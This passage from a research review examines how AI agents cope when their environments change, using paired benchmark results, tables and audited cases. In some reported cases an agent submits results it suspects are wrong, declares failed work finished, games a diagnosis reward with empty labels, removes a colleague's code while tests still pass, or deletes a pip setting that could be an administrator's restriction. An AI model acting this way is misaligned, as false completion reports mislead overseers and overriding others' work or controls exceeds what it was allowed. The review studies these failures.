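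Some changes produce no error. One task asks for the number of lines in a set of log files that contain each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The changed version stores the same text in UTF-16, an encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, the small model GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and submitted them anyway.

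Singh and colleagues tested seven models in one scaffold, with five attempts at each task. They used pairs built from three collections of command-line tasks, with 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
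|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
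| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |
| Average loss (points) | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Every model's score fell on every set. The drop in points can mislead because a model that rarely succeeds has few points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points, which is less than the average loss but two thirds of its successes. GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth of its successes.

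Scores on the original tasks were also a poor guide to which model would do best once the environment was changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones.

Building the pairs with GPT-5.5 affects the comparison in two opposite ways. The changes target GPT-5.5's own assumptions, which might put it at a disadvantage. This effect is probably small, since the other models ran into the changed component in at least 90% of their attempts, and few successful attempts avoided it. But AGNI also discards every change that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight attempts, which favours GPT-5.5 by an amount nobody has measured.

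### Noticing a change and acting on it

Singh and colleagues also ran a third version of the Endless Terminals tasks, in which the instruction stated what had changed but gave no advice on what to do about it. They measured how much of the loss this recovered:

recovery = (success when told − success when not told) ÷ (success on the original − success when not told)

The average was 71.7%, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. So most of the loss came from having to discover the change, and the agents could often do the work once they knew about it. But the hint gave them a lot of help, because it identified the one fact that mattered out of thousands about the machine. A company could write notes about its systems for the agent, but it would have to guess which facts to include.

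The agents' difficulty usually came after they had noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, labelled the stages that each run reached on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. By these labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised something unexpected about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully changed its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of runs.

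More reasoning before each action helped some models. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and its loss shrank from 44.0 points to 32.6. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

Retraining also helped, but the results give reason not to treat the stage labels as instructions. Singh and colleagues began with Qwen3-8B, a small model that passed 36.3% of the original tasks and 7.1% of the changed ones. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its more successful attempts.

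| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same 4,000 | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| The same, with an added reward for diagnosing failures and trying new fixes | 53.9% | 25.1% |

Ordinary training improved both scores but widened the gap between them from 29 points to 46. Including changed tasks in the training greatly raised the score on changed tasks without lowering the other score. The test tasks were new to the model, but AGNI had produced their changes in the same way as those in training. On TB-Lite, which has a different source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. ECHO, an alternative training method that also teaches the model to predict the terminal's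 output, reached 26.3% on the changed Endless Terminals tasks without training on any changed tasks.

The last row of the table shows the effect of rewarding the agent for diagnosing its failures, which successful runs tend to include. The agent followed 88.2% of failures with a step it labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%, but it also issued far more commands that failed and solved fewer tasks. The reward could detect the label and a new command, but not whether the diagnosis was right.

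### Faulty tools, renamed fields and rephrased requests

AGNI makes a different change for every task. The alternative is to apply the same few kinds of change to all tasks, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their three robustness measures share one formula:

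robustness = accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, limited to a maximum of 1

| Measure | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault robustness | Injected a timeout, server error or similar fault into 20% of calls | Near 1 for most models |
| Environment robustness | Renamed fields and tool parameters, altered date and time formats, wrapped replies in an extra layer | Near 1 for most models |
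| Prompt robustness | Had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each request, with typing errors, abbreviations and fragments | Wide differences between models |

Rabanser and colleagues find this pattern counterintuitive, because the agents cope with technical failures but do worse when the wording changes. This may be partly because the technical changes were mild. In their published pseudocode for injecting faults, the software around the tool tries to recover up to three times before it passes an error to the agent, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%. With faults in 20% of calls, the agent would therefore see an error in only about 2% of calls.

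On τ-bench, a tool might return "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", or "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". But when the testers renamed a parameter that the agent had to supply, they also gave the agent a tool description with the new name, which made the change less of a surprise. This resembles the version of Singh and colleagues' experiment in which the instruction disclosed the change. A real supplier might rename a parameter without updating the description.

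A robustness score has to be read alongside the agent's original accuracy, because it measures only how much of that accuracy the agent keeps. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page of results for that 2024 model, reports a perfect 1.000 for both faults and rewording on τ-bench, where the model solved only 20.5% of tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* reports 60.3% accuracy for a much more capable agent, with scores of 1.000 for faults, 0.894 for changed fields and 0.872 for rewording. With 26 tasks, each is worth nearly 4 percentage points, so the last two scores each correspond to a loss of about two tasks. Scores are also capped at 1, so a chance loss of accuracy lowers the score but a chance gain is not recorded.

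Rewording tasks hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer phrases it. In open-ended research, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

The leading agents of mid-2026 therefore tolerated occasional tool errors and renamed or reformatted fields, at least in these mild forms. They mostly tolerated rewording when the task allowed few actions, but several did not when the task was open-ended. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes are a limited sample and leave out common events such as a new version of a tool's interface or a reorganised database.

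Targeted changes do more harm than general ones. Applying the same formula to the average scores in Singh and colleagues' experiment gives 0.63, 0.59 and 0.71 for the three sets. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but the gap is probably because AGNI searches for the weak point in each task, which a general list of changes usually misses.

### A different interpreter

An agent's environment also includes the software that runs its commands, and the agent can come to depend on that software during training. Many agents act by writing short blocks of Python. A persistent interpreter keeps the variables from one block for the next block to use, while a stateless interpreter discards them after every turn.

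May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on examples from a persistent interpreter and another on examples from a stateless one. They ran each copy on both interpreters. In the main task, the agent inspects items with hidden values and weights, keeps a table of what it finds, and tries to pick the most valuable set under a weight limit. The score is the value of its selection as a fraction of the best possible value.

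May and colleagues also changed the number of tool calls that a single block could make. Gathering the information takes about 50 calls, so a limit of 80 lets the agent finish in one block and a limit of 25 interrupts it. These are the average scores on 25 test tasks:

| Trained on | Run on | Limit of 80 calls | Limit of 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
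| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With the limit at 80, the agent trained on a persistent interpreter lost its table after every turn when it ran on a stateless one, and rebuilt it. It still chose fairly good sets but used 4.4 times as many tokens, so a tester who recorded only the score would have missed most of the problem.

With the limit at 25, the agent never reached the end of its list. The limit stopped the inspection partway, the interpreter discarded the unfinished table, and the agent started again from the beginning. On average, it made 681 inspection calls but reached only about 26 different items.

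The two changes reduce performance far more together than separately. Moving to the stateless interpreter reduces it by 0.16 when the limit is 80, and lowering the limit reduces it by 0.11 when the interpreter stays the same. Making both changes reduces it by 0.70. A tester who made one change at a time would have found two modest losses and had no reason to expect so large a combined loss. Wan and Wang had the same difficulty with combinations when they damaged images and questions together.

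The table also shows that an apparent improvement can do harm. The agent trained on a stateless interpreter scored 0.51 at home and 0.23 on the persistent one, even though keeping the variables takes nothing away from it. (Each interpreter came with its own instructions and examples, so the comparison is between two packages and doesn't isolate the effect of memory.)

May and colleagues tried to reverse the collapse by preserving the variables whenever the limit interrupted a block, but this closed only 17% of the gap. When they also told the agent which variables had survived, it started over in 31% of the turns after an interruption, down from 86%, but its score did not improve. Disclosure had recovered most of the loss for Singh and colleagues' agents. May and colleagues' agent, however, was a small model that had learned one way of working from a thousand examples, and its prompt still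 included a notice that the interpreter had been reset.

May and colleagues found the larger loss under the tighter limit again when they retrained two other small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not detect it in two other kinds of task, where the agent worked in shorter blocks and the limit rarely interrupted it. They expect the exact size of the losses to depend on the task and scaffold. An agent built on a large general model was probably trained on many kinds of interpreter and may adjust more easily.

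Some evidence suggests that such dependencies are common in practice. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examined 433 agent systems that their developers had packaged to run in containers. It reports that in 327 of them (75.5%), at least one requirement of the agent's framework applied to the way the system was deployed. This share includes every system with such a requirement, whether or not the system met it.

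### Written advice in a new setting

An agent's instructions can carry assumptions too. Teams that run agents often collect lessons from earlier failures in a playbook, a page or so of written advice that they add to the prompt. Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, had a stronger model write playbooks from one agent's runs, then gave them unchanged to agents with other models, subject areas or context lengths. (Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once.)

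The advice often transferred well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Playbooks raised success by as much as 23.6 percentage points when the models always chose the most probable word. But for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a little randomness in word choice reversed the benefit. On one set of tasks, the same playbook raised the model's success rate by 6.9 points without the randomness and lowered it by 16.0 points with it.

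The results were much weaker on TAU2-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Lin and colleagues tested 135 combinations of playbook, model and subject. About seven would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which only one effect met. On average, a playbook worked 1.72 points better in the subject it came from than in the other two.

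Lin and colleagues chose individual cases to illustrate how advice can go wrong. In one, a playbook's routine for telecoms complaints led the agent to send the customer an unnecessary compensation certificate in an airline task, and success on that task fell from 62% to 12%.

They also moved a playbook for web research from a context length of 32,000 tokens to one of 128,000, a change that was meant to help. At the longer length, the playbook raised Qwen3-32B's average number of tool calls from 10.4 to 24.7 and the share of runs in which the agent repeated an identical search from 17.3% to 39.3%. The share of runs in which the agent submitted an answer within ten tool calls fell from 78% without the playbook to 30% with it. The changes at the shorter length were smaller and statistically uncertain.

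A new playbook written from Qwen3-32B's own failures raised the number of tool calls even further, to 36.1, with no clear gain in accuracy. So the move to a new setting, with stopping advice perhaps tuned to the shorter length, may not be the whole cause of the increase. Lin and colleagues recommend checking any playbook, old or new, in the setting where it will run, and checking cost and stopping as well as success.

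### From a drop in score to a failure rate

None of these experiments measures how often agents fail in real use. AGNI keeps a change only if it defeats the original reference solution, so a large drop in performance is partly built into the design. Its result estimates how often an agent fails once a change of this kind has happened. To estimate the failure rate in real use, a tester also needs to know how often such changes happen.

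Let *q* be the share of jobs in which a change of this kind is present, *f* the failure rate without one and *f*′ the failure rate with one. The overall failure rate is (1 − *q*)*f* + *qf*′, a weighted average like the one in the earlier bound for untested contexts. For GPT-5.5 on Endless Terminals, *f* is 3.0% and *f*′ is 25.5%, so the overall rate is 3.2% if one job in a hundred contains such a change and 14.3% if half do. The experiment is compatible with either rate because it does not measure *q*.

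Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how realistic each change was on a scale from 1 to 5, and 72% of the changes scored at least 4, meaning that they were at least recognisable from real deployments. A realistic change can still be rare, however. The value of *f*′ is also uncertain, because they chose their final sets to cover a range of difficulty and realism, not to match how often each change occurs. They state that their failure rates "only reflect performance on these simple curated tests".

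Rabanser and colleagues explain why nobody can supply *q* for agents in general. Engineers who calculate the reliability of a conventional system begin with an operational profile, the distribution of demands the system will face. A general-purpose agent has no fixed profile, because it may encounter tools, web pages and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. A company with one agent is in a better position, because it could count how often its folders, credentials and software versions differ from what the agent expects.

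The selection can make *f*′ too low as well as too high. In real use, a person might notice that the agent is stuck and tell it what has changed, which would reduce failures. On the other hand, AGNI makes one change at a time, and May and colleagues' results show how badly two changes can combine. AGNI also excludes any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame, including those a competent human could have handled. And every change is in place before the agent starts, so the agent never has to discover that something it checked earlier is no longer true.

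A matched pair can establish what caused a drop in score. When GPT-5.5 passes 97.0% of tasks and then 74.5% of the same tasks with one assumption broken, the broken assumption is responsible, and a tester can read the runs to see how. This shows that a high score can depend on unstated conditions in the benchmark. The ranking of models is also informative, although GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the seven and newer models may lose less.

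A smaller loss is not always better, because these graders reward an agent for getting past the obstacle. In one task, the agent had to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages, and AGNI had added a setting that stopped pip from searching the public package index. The successful agent deleted the setting, which was reasonable because its assignment was to make pip work. On a company's machine, an administrator might have added the same setting to keep out unapproved software, or made a folder read-only on purpose. The company might prefer an agent that stopped to ask, but that agent would fail the test.

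## Experiments that change the environment during the work

Every change in the AGNI experiments was in place before the agent's first command. In ordinary use, the environment also changes while the agent works, as when a colleague edits the same file, a session expires or an appointment moves. Most benchmarks cannot measure how an agent handles such changes, because nothing in them changes unless the agent changes it. In these benchmarks, rechecking a fact before acting on it uses more tokens without improving the agent's score.

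*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) demonstrates this problem using an agent that operates a graphical interface. In one task, a notification disappears after 4 seconds, but an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B takes 5.3 seconds to respond. The agent succeeded every time when the interface waited for it and failed every time when the interface ran live, even though it had picked the right target. No number of extra trials with a waiting interface would have revealed this failure. Another task, with a moving balloon, shows that response time is not the only factor. Clicks based on the first screenshot always missed at the higher speeds, while clicks based on the latest one always hit, even though the response times were identical.

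### Events that arrive while the agent works

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to longer tasks on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Messages and other events arrive on their own schedule, and the clock runs while the model generates text. In one task, the agent must message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. The grader checks every action that changes something against a list of required actions, and also checks the timing.

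The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But GPT-5's results at three levels of reasoning effort show a pattern that a still test would hide:

| Reasoning effort | Long series of actions | Adapting to events | Meeting deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More reasoning raised the scores in the first two columns but lowered them on tasks with deadlines, where GPT-5 took too long to think. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time spent generating text, GPT-5's score on the deadline tasks at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. The model and tasks were the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of generation time. A developer who chose the reasoning effort with the best score in the first column would have chosen the worst setting for tasks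 with deadlines.

The comparison between the first two columns is weaker evidence because the two columns cover different tasks. Tasks that involve adapting to events may be harder even without the events.

### One run, continued twice

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents handle changes during a task by running the first part of the task once and the rest twice. The experimenters stop the agent partway and save its history, files, tools and settings. They then run one continuation from the saved state as it is, and another from the same state with an update, such as a colleague's change to the code that the agent is about to edit. The continuation without the update shows whether the agent could have finished from that point anyway.

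The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of change, with ten scenarios for each. Some kinds affect the code or the running system, some the requirements, and some the evidence the agent relies on. Each change can arrive at any of nine points, spaced from 10% to 90% of the way through the relevant part of a reference solution, so each system is tested on 1,080 pairs of continuations. Huang and colleagues include a change only if ignoring it can spoil an otherwise successful run and the agent can still finish successfully with its own tools, so some loss is built into the design, as it is with AGNI.

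Their main measure is the paired success rate. Let *C* be 1 if the unchanged continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *S* be the same for the changed one. Then

credit for a pair = *C* × *S*

and the paired success rate is the average credit, with each kind of change weighted equally. Suppose an agent faces ten equally weighted pairs. It succeeds in both continuations of two pairs, only in the unchanged continuation of four, only in the changed one of one, and in neither continuation of the other three. Its success rate is 60% without the change and 30% with it, but its paired success rate is 20%. Of its six successes without the change, it kept two, or 33%. (A pair also earns credit if the agent finishes correctly before the change is due. This added nothing measurable to GPT-6 Astra's score and less than a point to Claude Fable 5.1's.)

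Huang and colleagues tested 17 systems, each a model in a particular scaffold. All of them did worse with the change. These are eight of the results:

| System | Success, unchanged | Success, changed | Paired success | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
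| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 8.83% | 29.15% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23% | 1.16% | 0.90% | 6.02% |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the effect of the change. A model's output is partly random, so a second unchanged continuation would also lose some successes, and Huang and colleagues did not control for this. But if a system succeeds in 67% of unchanged continuations, repeating them from the same saved states should preserve at least 67% of those successes on average. GPT-6 Astra kept only 30% with the change, so chance cannot explain most of the loss.

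The results also lack confidence intervals. The 120 scenarios share only 23 starting snapshots of code, so the 1,080 pairs provide much less independent evidence than 1,080 separate tests would. For example, the difference in paired success between Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro is too small to support a ranking. The drop in success when the environment changes is far larger and occurs in all 17 systems.

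The strongest systems did worse when the environment changed later in the work. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20 points lower for changes at the last three scheduled moments than for changes at the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower, while GLM-5.3-Flash's was 3 points higher. The losses may arise because an agent that has done more work has more to revise. But systems go about the work differently, so the same scheduled moment can fall at different stages of it.

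### What counts as success

A continuation succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. Some checks cover the task itself, and others cover whether the agent preserved other people's work, avoided forbidden actions and stayed within its token budget. The changed continuation also has to pass checks on whether the agent looked at the new state and recovered properly. These additional checks alone could lower the score, even if the agent was no less careful. If an agent passed each independent check 90% of the time, it would pass all of them 53% of the time with six checks and 43% of the time with eight.

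One audited case shows why the extra requirements can be useful. GPT-5.6 Sol had to change the web framework Django so that it cancels steps that add and then remove the same database index. Partway through, a colleague added a function that controls when such steps may be combined, and other code could rely on it. The agent first used the function, then deleted it and compared the names directly. All 39 original tests passed, and only the check for preserved work detected that the colleague's function was missing.

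Huang and colleagues published 24 such audits of GPT-5.6 Sol, two for each kind of change. The agent succeeded in 11 of the unchanged continuations and 4 of the changed ones. In five of the seven audits where it succeeded only in the unchanged continuation, the agent still passed the original task after the change but failed a preservation check. The Django case is one of these. In another, the agent's program accepted confirmations from a worker process that the system had already replaced. A company would want to know about both faults. In a third case, the agent made the right change to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but also added a test. Many teams would welcome the test, but the agent failed because adding it put its edits outside the permitted scope.

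The loss can be much smaller when success is defined differently. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) inserted conflicting edits into code that an agent was working on, told the agent that the user had made them, and graded the result with the task's own tests. Nine models' scores fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%, and it still solved 96% of the tasks it had solved in most of its undisturbed runs. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.5 was 95%.

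The grading isn't the only difference. In SWE-Touch the user's edit is wrong and the agent has to overrule it, whereas in the Django case the colleague's work is valid and has to survive. An agent that overwrote everybody else's changes could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Both situations matter in practice, since Tan and colleagues found that users had changed the repository in 59.0% of a set of real coding sessions. (That count includes edits that do not conflict with the agent's task.)

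A further experiment gives better evidence that the agents are partly responsible. Huang and colleagues kept the requirements the same but gave five systems progressively more help, starting with a notice of the change, then adding a view of the current state, and finally a fresh start without the dialogue from before the change. Together, these raised paired success by 6.0 to 8.7 points, and removing the old dialogue contributed the most in four of the five systems. Raising the token budget from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points.

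Even with all this help, paired success was only 10.9% to 17.5%. A system can rarely earn paired credit on a task it would have failed anyway. Qwen3.8-27B's paired success must have risen from 4.3% to at least 10.3%, and its success rate in the main results was 13.2% when the environment did not change. Unless the help also improved its unchanged runs, most of this system's loss came from missing information and an outdated history. The scoring was equally strict throughout, so it cannot explain the improvement.

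### Stale evidence and the scores of zero

All 17 systems had a paired success rate of zero on two kinds of change. In one, the agent's tools or session changed so that earlier calls were no longer valid. In the other, the agent's evidence was out of date. These two kinds make up a sixth of the total weight, and leaving them out would raise GPT-6 Astra's paired success rate from 20.3% to 24.4%.

A paired success rate is zero if the agent fails every *unchanged* continuation, whatever it does after the change, so the zeros don't prove that no current agent can handle these changes. The audits include two cases of each kind, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed the unchanged continuation in all four. In the two tool and session cases, it handled at least part of the change, working in the correct new session in one and preserving the updated interface in the other, but it failed the underlying task in both.

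There are also only ten scenarios, and testing each at nine moments is closer to making ten observations than 90. By the earlier calculation for clean records, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Huang and colleagues did confirm that a scripted solution could complete each scenario with the agent's tools.

In one of the stale-evidence cases, the agent had to add a library called joblib to a version report in scikit-learn. During the task, its source of evidence about the task switched to an outdated copy. The agent switched the source back, made the edit, and passed the task's tests. It still failed because it never queried the restored source before editing, and because its edits again exceeded the permitted scope. The outdated evidence did no harm this time because nothing in the code had changed.

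Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, illustrate the difference between acting on stale information and acting unsafely with an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot to live use. A routine audit and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. A strict version check would block the agent in both cases, while a check of the relevant facts at the time of promotion would block it only after the failed validation. A test that requires the agent to recheck the data every time measures a sensible habit, and the failure rate it reports will be higher than the rate of harmful mistakes.

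Stale information does cause wrong outcomes, though, as Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, found by grading only what the agent finally committed. In their clinic task, the agent reads a session's location, and the location changes once the agent starts to book. The original page stays available throughout. What varies is the information on the confirmation screen:

| Information at confirmation | Correct bookings by Claude Opus 5 |
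|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the page | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the new location | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 5 did much better in an insurance task, where the limit on a payment changed before approval. It checked the policy again without prompting and approved the right amount in all 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in 1 case out of 10 without help, and in 9 out of 10 when the approval screen showed the current policy. The samples are small, and Sonnet 5's gain was no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. Even so, Opus 5's ten correct approvals are evidence against a general inability to handle stale information, and the clinic results show that success in one application doesn't guarantee success in another.

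*STT-Arena* (2026) finds the same weakness in tasks where routes and resources change. Agents often kept to the original plan and repeated nearly identical tool calls, for instance to take a blocked route, without first checking the current state.

### Notes from an older version

An agent's memory can also carry outdated information into a new job. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The World Won't Stay Still*, using successive versions of a simulated online shop. From one starting shop, they generated 50 sequences of versions that first added features, then added shortcuts between existing data, and finally removed some tools. The shop changed between jobs, not during them.

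Removing tools could lead an agent to waste many calls. GPT-5 averaged 8.1 tool calls per task in the original shop and 20.6 in the last version, while the share of task steps it completed fell from 56% to 45%. Li and colleagues attribute the extra calls to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer existed.

They then gave agents either a raw record of earlier interactions or a written summary of them. The table gives the share of steps completed in the version with tools removed:

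| Model | No memory | Raw record | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 40.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.9% | 35.8% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.2% | 37.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.4% | 38.0% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 33.3% | 43.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest case of an agent being misled by summaries. Across all four versions of the shop, summaries increased its tool calls from 4.9 to 9.9 per task and lowered its success rate from 48.5% to 45.8%, whereas raw records raised its success rate slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries over-generalised about which tools were available, so the agent looked for tools that were no longer there. In a smaller trial with airline bookings, summaries lowered the same model's success rate from 47% to 34%, while raw records left it unchanged.

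The effect is not universal. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with summaries after the tools disappeared, and GPT-5 made only half as many calls. A summary can evidently help an agent avoid repeating old mistakes as well as mislead it. These models are also about a year old. Still, the experiment shows that memory tested in a fixed environment may have a different effect after an update, as Lin and colleagues' playbooks did in a new setting.

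### Building on earlier work

An agent's own earlier work can also change its environment. A benchmark task usually starts from code that its developers wrote and tested, but a company's second request to an agent starts from whatever the agent left behind after the first, including mistakes that nobody noticed.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, using the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never learns the result. A chain counts as completed if every hidden test passes at the end. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests when given each one separately, but only 51% of the chains. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 66.7% of the chains. *EvoClaw* reports a similar drop on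 another benchmark, from over 80% of tasks solved in isolation to under 38% when each task built on the last.

Much of this drop comes from compounding the chance of failure on each request. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 requests without a failure 36% of the time. In the experiment, agents completed 39% of chains without ever missing a request or breaking an earlier test. (The 51% is higher because it includes chains that the agent repaired.) The headline figures alone therefore do not show that mistakes make later requests harder.

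For that, Cuadron and Gupta compared how often agents failed the next request after a success and after an unnoticed failure. Requests that follow a failure may be harder anyway, so they also had three of the models attempt those same requests on the original developers' code. The percentages are failure rates on the new request's own tests, which leaves out failures that it merely inherited:

| Model | After a success | After an unnoticed failure | Same requests, developers' code |
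|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

For GPT-6 Astra, harder requests explain about 9 points of the 24-point difference between the first two columns, and the broken code explains about 15. The effect of the broken code is larger for Kimi K3, at 19 points, and uncertain for Claude Fable 5, with a 95% interval of −2 to 20 points. When the earlier work had passed its tests, agents built on their own code nearly as successfully as on human code, with an average difference of 1 point.

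The agents' own tests gave them little warning of failures. Before 97% of their submissions, the agents ran tests they had chosen or written themselves. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests for their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the failure rate without one was roughly 9%, less than a percentage point higher. Agents may test more carefully when a request is hard, which would hide some of the benefit of testing, but a passing run was clearly poor evidence that the work was complete. An agent that has misunderstood a request can easily write tests with the same misunderstanding.

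Agents also broke their own earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it needed to preserve. It found that the latest commit had introduced the feature in question, concluded that nothing depended on it, and redesigned it. That commit was the agent's own work on an earlier request, and two of that request's tests then failed.

Language models judged the 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 of them (17%) to the benchmark's hidden tests, which were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it, so the absolute failure rates are probably too high. The comparison with the developers' code is less vulnerable to this problem because both are evaluated on the same requests and tests.

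A second agent would not have been a dependable check. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, the models judged finished work correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A correct outside signal helped much more, even without detail. A single message that verification had failed, followed by one repair attempt, raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, but it also increased by 3 to 9 points the share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test. When the repair succeeded, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been correct from the start.

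## Simulated settings compared with real ones

The experiments described so far compare test environments with each other, so they do not show how closely any of them resembles real use. To measure that, a researcher has to run the same agent in the simulated and real settings and keep everything else unchanged. The user is one of the easier parts of a deployment to switch between simulated and real.

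Many tests of customer-service agents rely on a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. In τ-bench, which supplied Rabanser and colleagues' airline tasks, the simulator receives a written goal, such as returning one item from an order, and chats with the agent about it. The agent consults a database and has to follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database ended in the right state. Because the simulator only exchanges messages, a person can replace it without any other change to the test.

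### People in place of simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and grouped the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They then chose three tasks from each level and gave each participant four of the 18.

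To compare people with the simulator, they calculated a calibration error:

error = sum over levels of (share of human attempts at that level) × |success with people − success with the simulator|

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. Its average with the simulator was 50%, because the six levels of simulator success run evenly from 0% to 100%. The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. With participants, the agent completed 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed three times in five. The simulator therefore made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

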